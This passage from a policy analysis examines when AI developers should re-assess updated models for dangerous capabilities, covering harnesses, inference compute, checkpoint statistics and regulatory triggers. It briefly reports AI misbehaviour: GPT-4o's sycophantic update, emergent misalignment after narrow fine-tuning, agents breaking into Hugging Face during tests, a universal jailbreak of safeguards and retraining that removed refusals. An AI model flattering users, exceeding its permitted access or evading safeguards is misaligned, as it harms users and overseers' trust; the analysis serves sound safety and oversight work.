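Like effective compute, the measure fails when a model without the technique can't do the task at all. Davidson and colleagues give the example of an agent that used GPT-4 and laboratory robots to synthesise several chemicals. This failure is a problem for a retesting rule, because the most important case is a model that can do something dangerous for the first time.

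### Reasoning training and inference compute

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to reinforcement learning for reasoning. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores. From it, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on graduate-level science questions. Comparisons between two Claude models gave estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10.

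Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used for these models. This is consistent with DeepSeek R1, where an even smaller addition brought a large improvement. But Epoch AI had to guess which model each reasoning model was built on, and it calls its estimates highly uncertain. Roughly half of the gain in the Claude comparison came from letting the model reason for longer, which made its output 10 to 20 times as long.

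The gains were also uneven. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including one in which the model has to guess where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suspects that reasoning training works best where a computer can easily check the answer, as in maths and programming. A computer can also check whether an exploit works, but someone would have to test a plan for growing a virus in a laboratory. If Epoch AI is right, reinforcement learning should raise the risk of cyberattacks faster than the risk of biological weapons, even when training in both areas uses the same amount of compute.

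The same amount of reinforcement learning can also help one model more than another. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower pre-training loss reached higher scores after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more data also improved faster as the amount of reinforcement learning grew. The paper claims this only for the range of compute it studied, but the results are a reason to doubt that a given percentage of training compute always produces the same gain in capability.

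More inference compute can improve results without training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a set of cybersecurity tasks with increasing token budgets. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a gain of around 22% on academic questions.

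AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found no ceiling to the gains from more inference compute on longer attacks. Progress rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, so going from 10 million to 100 million tokens helped about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million. Raising customers' token limit tenfold can therefore make an earlier dangerous capability test out of date.

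### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems.

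AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new release. (Neither simulation has active defenders, so the results show what the model can do to a weakly protected network.)

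The conclusion is plausible, but the step from 3 to 6 successes can't establish it. Fisher's exact test is the standard way to check such small samples. It starts from the 9 successes in 20 attempts and assumes that both checkpoints were equally good. The probability that exactly k of those successes fall to the older checkpoint is then:

P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the probabilities for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives about 0.185. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.37, so two equally capable checkpoints would show a difference at least this large about 37% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

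The Cooling Tower results slightly strengthen the evidence for a difference between the checkpoints. If the older checkpoint failed all ten attempts, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) indicates, the p-value for that simulation is 0.21. Pooling both simulations gives 3 successes in 20 attempts for the older checkpoint and 9 in 20 for the newer one, with a p-value of about 0.08.

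Combining many tests gives better evidence. Epoch AI merged about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that the newer checkpoint was much stronger than the older one. The newer checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while the older one was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead. Not every benchmark covered both checkpoints, but AISI was probably right that the model had improved.

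Epoch AI also identifies the newer checkpoint as the one that Anthropic gave to its partner companies on 7 April. If so, AISI's first published results were for a weaker model than the one those companies were using, and readers could not tell this from the model's name.

A screening test with ten attempts per version will usually miss even a large improvement. Suppose an update doubles a model's success rate, from 30% to 60%. Fisher's test would show a significant difference only about one time in eight. If the old version succeeded three times, the new one would have to succeed nine times for the difference to be significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a developer would need between 40 and 50 attempts with each version, which is expensive when one attempt can use 100 million tokens.

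Finding no significant improvement in a screening test is a poor reason to skip a full assessment unless the test was large enough to detect one. A rule that requires a full assessment only after a statistically significant gain also gives developers a reason to test less, because running fewer attempts makes a significant result less likely.

Large batteries of tests have the opposite problem. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Combining the results, as Epoch AI did, reduces both problems. Counting the steps a model completes can also help, because failing at step 31 shows far more skill than failing at step 2.

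Tests that are too easy can't show whether an update has made a model more capable. Epoch AI notes that scores were near the maximum on several of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, so those benchmarks could hardly have shown a gap. AISI had the same problem with its set of shorter tasks. Mythos Preview completed the six longest of them on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A developer that screened the next update with those six tasks would find no improvement, however much stronger the model had become.

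### One model on two harnesses

Changing the harness made a much clearer difference than the one between AISI's two checkpoints, though on a test that has little to do with danger. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. The score reflects how many actions the model needs compared with people.

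ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately simple and lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The table shows the scores for different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
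|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning the model did heavily affected its score on the standard harness but barely affected it on the adapter. The best run also cost less on the adapter, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 on the standard harness, so a limit on inference spending would not have detected this change either.

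OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation became too long. The model therefore kept having to work out the game again. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised its score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI prefers the higher score, but it also uses these settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, so that score is closer to what customers get.

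People can easily mistake a change of harness for a change of model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second figure came from the standard harness. The fair comparison on that harness was 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement. A company would make the same error if it screened an update on a new harness but took the baseline's score from an old report. It has to rerun the baseline model on the new harness to separate the effect of the training from that of the harness.

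A 37-point gain on puzzle games is a good reason to repeat the cyber tests with the new harness, because a model that remembers its plan over hundreds of moves might well be better at a long network intrusion. But a developer can't predict from the puzzle scores how much better the model will be at hacking, or whether it will be better at all. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they require no knowledge of viruses or software flaws. ARC Prize itself cautions that they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

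### Misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Some updates change what a model tends to do without making it more capable. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a larger set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

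The 2026 paper suggests that a little narrow training can change a model so much because it mostly brings out a character the model could already play. The paper identifies a pattern of internal activity that is present before any fine-tuning and that training in four unrelated areas seems to strengthen. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without the fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

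This is hard to screen for with a few questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven, so some questions reveal much more of it than others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models with thirteen training datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Two models with the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways, so a developer that tracked only that rate could replace one problem with another without noticing.

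These experiments used data that researchers knew or suspected would cause problems, so they don't show how often ordinary updates have this effect. A developer could still accidentally train a model on a batch of flawed code. A compute threshold or a rule about "significantly more capable" models would miss the result, but the wording on tendencies in the EU's Code of Practice could catch it.

### When more training adds little

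The best evidence against expecting large gains from every update comes from OpenAI. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to make a near-final checkpoint as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

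The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they added web browsing and trained the model on specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. Its scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Much of that increase came from removing refusals rather than from new knowledge. The retrained model was still worse than experts at correcting faulty protocols.

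The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the others. The two models scored about the same on tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold.

To improve the model's hacking, researchers trained it on 264 security challenges and gave it a command line and a browser. The improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, the model completed no tasks without hints. Other methods, such as letting the model choose the best of several next actions, added at most four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or managing time badly, which the security training did not fix.

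OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI had an interest in that result because it wanted to release the model, but its researchers made a serious attempt to prove the opposite and tested more than the released version. The study's main weaknesses are that the training sets were small, the harnesses were simple, and nobody tried additional pre-training on the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and describe their results as noisy. The study also covers only one model from 2025, and a stronger model could start much closer to the threshold.

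The contrast with DeepSeek R1 is probably due to how much reinforcement learning each model had already had. R1 started from a model that had only been pre-trained, so reinforcement learning could improve it a lot. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, including on the general skills an agent needs, so another round aimed at hacking had little left to improve. The amount of extra compute doesn't capture this difference, so a developer would learn more by checking whether the model has already had much training of the same kind.

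Some named releases also bring only modest changes. Claude Opus 4.1 was one, and Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as another, at least in cybersecurity. On a benchmark of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI's index is right, the change between two checkpoints that were both called Mythos Preview may have affected hacking ability more than the later change to Mythos 5.

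## How updates escape reassessment, and proposed remedies

A developer can fully follow its retesting rule and still release an update without a full assessment, and often that is the right outcome. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither of Anthropic's conditions for a full assessment, and the automated tests that the company ran anyway found little change. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, thezvi argues that there has to be some threshold, because nobody wants a version 4.0.1 to need a complete round of tests. But after seeing Anthropic's conditions in use, he also found them "a little loose".

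An untested update is evidence only that the rule did not cover it, not that the developer wanted to avoid the tests. The public documents on the cases below do not establish such a motive.

### Baselines that move

Suppose a rule requires a full assessment after a 4× gain in effective compute, and a developer releases five updates, each with 1.4× the effective compute of the previous version. If the developer compares each update only with the previous version, every gain is 1.4× and no update needs a full assessment. If it compares each one with the last fully assessed model, the gains are 1.4×, 2.0×, 2.7×, 3.8× and 5.4×, so the fifth update needs a full assessment. Under the first method, ten such updates would raise effective compute 29× without requiring a full assessment.

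The developer's best reply is that neighbouring versions are easier to compare because they can run on the same harness and take the same tests. The tests that an old baseline model took may now be too easy to separate strong models. This is a good reason to rerun the old model on new tests, but not to replace it as the baseline. Multiplying the gains from each step doesn't reliably give the total gain, because the errors multiply too. If each of the five comparisons understates the gain by 10%, the developer calculates a total gain of 3.2× instead of 5.4× and wrongly concludes that it is below 4×.

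The remedy is to count changes cumulatively from the last full assessment until the developer completes another. Google DeepMind counts this way in its current framework, as Anthropic did until February 2026. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar effect because it requires a company to compare an update with the justification in its current Model Report. For high-risk systems, the AI Act also measures from a fixed point, the initial conformity assessment, but its reference to "a change" leaves some doubt about whether small updates are counted together. Schnurr's periodic check on accumulated small updates would remove much of that doubt.

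The other rules offer less protection. OpenAI's danger thresholds do not move with each release, so small gains add up, but they count only once they bring a model near the next threshold. Anthropic's current baseline moves whenever the company publishes an analysis of a new model's risks, even a short one. California, New York and Illinois do not specify a baseline. The EU's one-third rule does not specify which version is the original when several companies modify a model in turn. Anthropic and the states could fix their rules by adding a few words to make the last fully assessed model the baseline.

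### Gains that the rule does not count

If a rule counts only training compute, a developer can add a harness, raise the limit on inference compute or open a model to more users without coming any closer to triggering a reassessment. A dispute in February 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which kind of update a developer has made.

That month, Google released what it called "a major upgrade" to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its model uses more inference compute on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* had reported 45.1% for the earlier version. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the score rose from 41.0% to 48.4%. Google's announcement of the upgrade contained no safety results.

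Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, asked publicly whether he had missed the system card. He objected that companies that disclose risks attract scrutiny, while those that publish nothing get "a free pass". In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi reports that Google corrected its first statement, then argued that the upgrade did not trigger its Frontier Safety Framework. Google also said it had run extra safety tests and would share them soon. This account of Google's position is second-hand, and thezvi found both the argument and the delay unacceptable.

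Google DeepMind published the results later in February in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which reports a full evaluation of that model "focusing on Deep Think mode". By then it was clear that the upgraded Deep Think was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro, as thezvi explains. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, instead calls the Deep Think upgrade the technical foundation of 3.1 Pro. On either account, the two products shared a core newer than Gemini 3 Pro.

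In the full evaluation, the model reached none of Google's critical capability levels. The results by area were mixed:

- On AI research tasks, its average score rose to 1.27 from Gemini 3 Pro's 1.04, on a scale adjusted for human performance. In one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94.
- It solved three situational awareness challenges almost every time, which no earlier model had managed consistently. It was inconsistent on the others.
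- In cybersecurity, Gemini 3.1 Pro was stronger than Gemini 3 Pro and, like it, passed the alert threshold. Deep Think mode did not add to this, even with a lot of inference compute, and did considerably worse once the testers allowed for its cost.

The documents show that Google tested Deep Think and published the results after release, but not whether the full evaluation was complete when subscribers first got the upgrade. Google DeepMind says in the model card that it tests "at a fixed cadence and when a significant capability jump is detected". A rise of almost 40 points on ARC-AGI-2 looks like a significant jump, but Google could fairly answer that getting better at puzzles need not mean getting better at dangerous tasks, and that the cyber results support this.

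Six months earlier, the company had handled a similar product differently. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had its own model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 1 August 2025). The Decoder reported that the card described a comprehensive review under the Frontier Safety Framework.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, offered the best defence of Google while people still believed that only the harness, the software around the model, had changed. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he argued that anyone willing to build a harness and pay for more inference compute could already go far beyond Deep Think. On this view, the mistake was testing earlier models with too little compute. If testers had asked what a model could do with $1,000 of inference and a very good harness, Deep Think's release would have changed little except convenience for casual users.

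But convenience matters, because it is hard to work out how to spend $1,000 well on one question. A company that sells a finished harness has done that work for everyone, including people who could not have done it themselves. thezvi therefore argues that if outsiders could already build a harness as good as the new one, the original assessment should have included one like it, and that otherwise the new harness needs its own tests. This distinction would work well as a rule.

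Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes reporting a curve of performance against compute instead of a single score. A simple version is:

S(c) = a + b × log₁₀(c)

Here S is the percentage of dangerous tasks that the model completes and c is the inference spending per attempt in dollars. If a and b are both 10, the model completes 20% of the tasks at $10 and 40% at $1,000. If the developer tested the model up to $1,000 and judged the risk acceptable at 40%, it could later raise customers' limit from $10 to $1,000 without new capability tests. A harness that increased b to 15 would raise the result at $1,000 to 55%, which the assessment did not cover.

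This remedy separates updates that move along a known curve from those that shift it, and it would eliminate some tests and add others. It does not help with wider access, because a and b stay the same when a million more people can use the model. OpenAI handles that separately by reviewing safety before each time it widens access.

### Judgments that stay inside the company

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how a company reviews an update it considers small.

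OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, it tests many minor adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and tests that. One adjustment in the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

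Before an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, had experts try the model by hand, checked its safety and then gave it to a small number of users. The safety checks concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes questions such as those about suicide. OpenAI tested only "potentially frontier models" for severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In its account, OpenAI does not say whether the April update counted as one or whether anyone ran those tests on it.

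None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated results looked good and the trial users liked it, so OpenAI released the update. It did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle".

The company can reasonably argue that a full assessment would not have found the flattery, because flattery is not a dangerous capability. The case is not evidence that dangerous capabilities went undetected, but it does show that a competent developer can misjudge the effects of an update even after testing its parts separately and together. If a company chooses tests according to how large it expects a change to be, it may skip the tests that would have shown the expectation was wrong.

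The label on a release can have the same effect as the forecast of its size. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available free to anyone on 25 March 2025, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. A Google product head told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". That label does little to change the risks of a product that anyone can use free online.

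A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that both development and assurance evaluations had taken place before release, and that a report would follow. A week after first giving that answer, Google had still not published a model card. Fortune noted that OpenAI had also published the system card for Deep Research, its research agent, weeks late. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers were still unhappy that the model card, which they called "minimal", lacked detail about outside tests and that Google had refused to confirm whether AISI had taken part. Google then replied that AISI and other outside testers check its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

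A public log of updates would have settled most of these questions. For each update, the developer would record the date, what changed (weights, harness, compute limit, safeguards or access), the baseline model, any screening test results, and why it did or did not run a full assessment. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations, which would provide about half of such a log. Anthropic provided the other half for Claude Opus 4.1 when it published the two conditions it had applied and its finding that the update met neither.

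Developers will object that entries could help competitors or attackers, for example by revealing that a filter has become weaker. This risk justifies a short delay or a redacted entry, with the full version going to a regulator. The log would also have to be compulsory, given Calvin's point about incentives. If only careful companies keep one, journalists will find faults in their entries but have no entries to examine from other companies.

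### Long use before release

Suppose a company finishes updating a model on 1 March and immediately uses it to run hundreds of agents that write the company's software. It starts selling the model on 1 September. If the company's rule requires a full assessment only before public release, the assessment can wait until August, and the company uses the model for almost six months without one. California's duty to publish a transparency report allows the same delay, because it is triggered by deployment, and an update used only by a company's own staff does not count as deployed.

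Companies have good reasons to want some freedom to use updated models internally before reassessing them. Staff are less likely than strangers to ask for help with a nerve agent, developers learn about a model by using it, and an expert panel wastes its time on a checkpoint that will change next week. These arguments are convincing for weapons but much weaker for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests, without any customer asking them to.

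Some rules already extend to internal use. California requires large developers to cover it in their frameworks. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the frameworks must address how a developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to agents that only its staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, welcomes this coverage but finds that only high cyber capability clearly triggers safeguards against a misaligned model inside the company.

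A sensible remedy would be for the developer to test for cyber capability and loss of control before the first large-scale internal use, and leave the weapons panels until shortly before release. The developer would also need to define "large-scale" by a number, such as how many agents run at once or how much they can do without approval. Otherwise a pilot project could grow for months without anyone deciding that it had become large-scale.

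The 2025 review also suggests a safety buffer, which is a gap between the last test result and the danger threshold that leaves room for better elicitation and later progress. If the buffer is large enough, a company would not have to complete every test just before a release. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already serve this purpose. The approach fails if progress between two rounds of tests is faster than the company expected, and the company cannot tell from a fixed buffer that this has happened.

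### A screening test for every release

Cumulative counting works only if the developer measures each update. A screening test for every release would supply those measurements. It would also remove the circularity in rules that apply only after someone notices an unexpected gain, since noticing the gain may itself require testing. Google DeepMind comes closest to this by screening after each round of post-training. thezvi praised Anthropic for running an abridged set of tests on Opus 4.1 when its policy did not require them.

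The GPT-4o update passed a broad set of automated tests, so requiring screening does not guarantee that it will catch every problem. The tests have to cover each serious danger, use the harness and compute limit that customers will have, and include enough attempts to detect a real improvement in capability.

OpenAI also concluded that it should give more weight to testers' impressions, and promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when the numbers look good. This practice is worth copying for dangerous capabilities. If an expert thinks an updated model has become noticeably better at planning an intrusion, that should be enough to order a full assessment, regardless of the model's average score.

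### Letting outsiders decide

A more demanding remedy would give the decision to someone who does not profit from the release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues for this in discussing OpenAI's April 2026 launch of a model with strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep those capabilities from ordinary users. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many kinds of request.

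OpenAI then changed the safeguards. It says external testers working for it confirmed that the final configuration blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. That may well be true, but the best-known independent result came from a version that customers never received. Transformer argues that the public therefore has no idea whether the safeguards are good enough. A rule for updates should treat a change to the safeguards between the last outside test and launch as a reason to repeat at least that test.

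Under OpenAI's policy, outside review of this kind happens only if the company decides that a release warrants it. The earlier version promised independent audits, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI did not carry them out, and calls this rule weaker but more honest.

Outsiders are also needed to settle what a company's policy means. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that the model had triggered the high-risk threshold for cybersecurity, but that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model's safety report.

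This dispute was about safeguards, and OpenAI had been cautious about the threshold itself. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treats the model as High in cybersecurity although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But the safeguards wording was already known to be unclear. In 2025, the critical review of the framework concluded that high cyber capability would "probably" trigger the safeguards, and perhaps only in models that could also act autonomously for long periods. A regulator with the power to interpret frameworks could have asked OpenAI to choose one reading before any model depended on it. The same power would be useful for phrases like "significantly more capable".

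The best objection to having a public body approve every update is that it would need secure access to unreleased models, need specialists in several dangers and have to answer within days. No such body has shown that it can do this for all the large developers at once. Random checks would cost much less. If a developer logs 20 decisions a year and the regulator re-examines each with a probability of 10%, the chance that it examines at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Managers would then have to expect an outsider to read some of their reasoning, and the regulator could concentrate its own tests on the cases where the reasoning was poor.

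### What strict triggers cost

Each of these remedies leads to more tests, and Anthropic has found that a tight schedule can make tests worse. Its three-month interval left teams less time to improve their methods. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly accuses OpenAI of rushing pre-release evaluations to avoid delaying a launch.

Strict rules can also delay safety improvements. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions late on a Sunday to reduce the model's flattery, then took about 24 hours from Monday to restore the earlier version. Both changes were updates, so a rule requiring 20 business days of evaluation first would have left users with the faulty model until at least 23 May. Ordinary updates can contain fixes too. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, Opus 4.1 cooperated with egregious misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4, and a month-long full assessment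 would have delayed that improvement.

An exemption can solve most of this problem. A developer should be able to return to a version and configuration that has already passed a full assessment without new tests, unless new evidence has undermined the old ones. Developers could also release emergency changes to instructions or filters immediately and run a screening test in the following days. The exemption should not cover new training, however urgent, because a developer cannot know in advance whether training to fix one fault will change the model's other behaviour. Without that limit, developers could avoid reassessment by calling an update a "safety fix", much as they can by calling it "experimental".

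Assessment costs would be highest for small developers relative to their revenue. If a full assessment cost $2 million, it would take 0.4% of annual revenue at a company with $500 million but 2% at one with $100 million, and assessing each further update would cost the same again. California's legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly. This spares many companies, but revenue is a poor indicator of what a model can do. A public institute could instead run the expensive tests for small developers whose screening results were worrying, so that they avoid the cost but their models are still tested.

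### Missed and needless tests

Any trigger will miss some updates that need a full assessment and require needless assessments of others. Suppose that 10 of a developer's next 100 updates need a full assessment. The table compares three possible triggers, using invented numbers. It gives each needless assessment a weight of 1 and shows the weighted total of errors for three different weights on a miss.

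| Trigger | Missed | Needless | Total if a miss costs 2 | Total if a miss costs 5 | Total if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 40 | 42 | 45 | **60** |
| Medium | 3 | 15 | 21 | **30** | 75 |
| Loose | 6 | 3 | **15** | 33 | 123 |

The loose trigger is best if a miss is less than 4 times as bad as a needless assessment, and the strict one is best if a miss is more than 12.5 times as bad. A missed update could in the worst case help someone start an epidemic, but that alone doesn't justify the strict trigger, since the estimate of how bad a miss is must also account for probability. Most missed updates would do no great harm, because other safeguards hold or because nobody tries to misuse the updated model.

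A team can also do only so many assessments well. In this example, the medium trigger sends 22 updates to full assessment, including 7 of the 10 that need it. If thorough tests detect the danger 90% of the time, the developer catches 6.3 of the 10 on average. The strict trigger sends 49 updates, including 9 of the 10, so the same staff can spend less than half as long on each. If these hurried tests detect the danger only half the time, the developer catches 4.5 on average. The strict trigger would catch more than the medium one only if the hurried tests detected the danger more than 70% of the time. A regulator that wants a stricter trigger should therefore ask how many assessments a company has the staff to do properly.

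The developer pays for every needless assessment and loses sales during the delay, while the public would bear most of the harm from a missed one. A developer that minimises its own costs, even in good faith, will therefore choose a looser trigger than the public would. Regulators could correct for this by setting the trigger themselves or by making a missed assessment more expensive for the developer. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than the $2 million assumed above for one full assessment.
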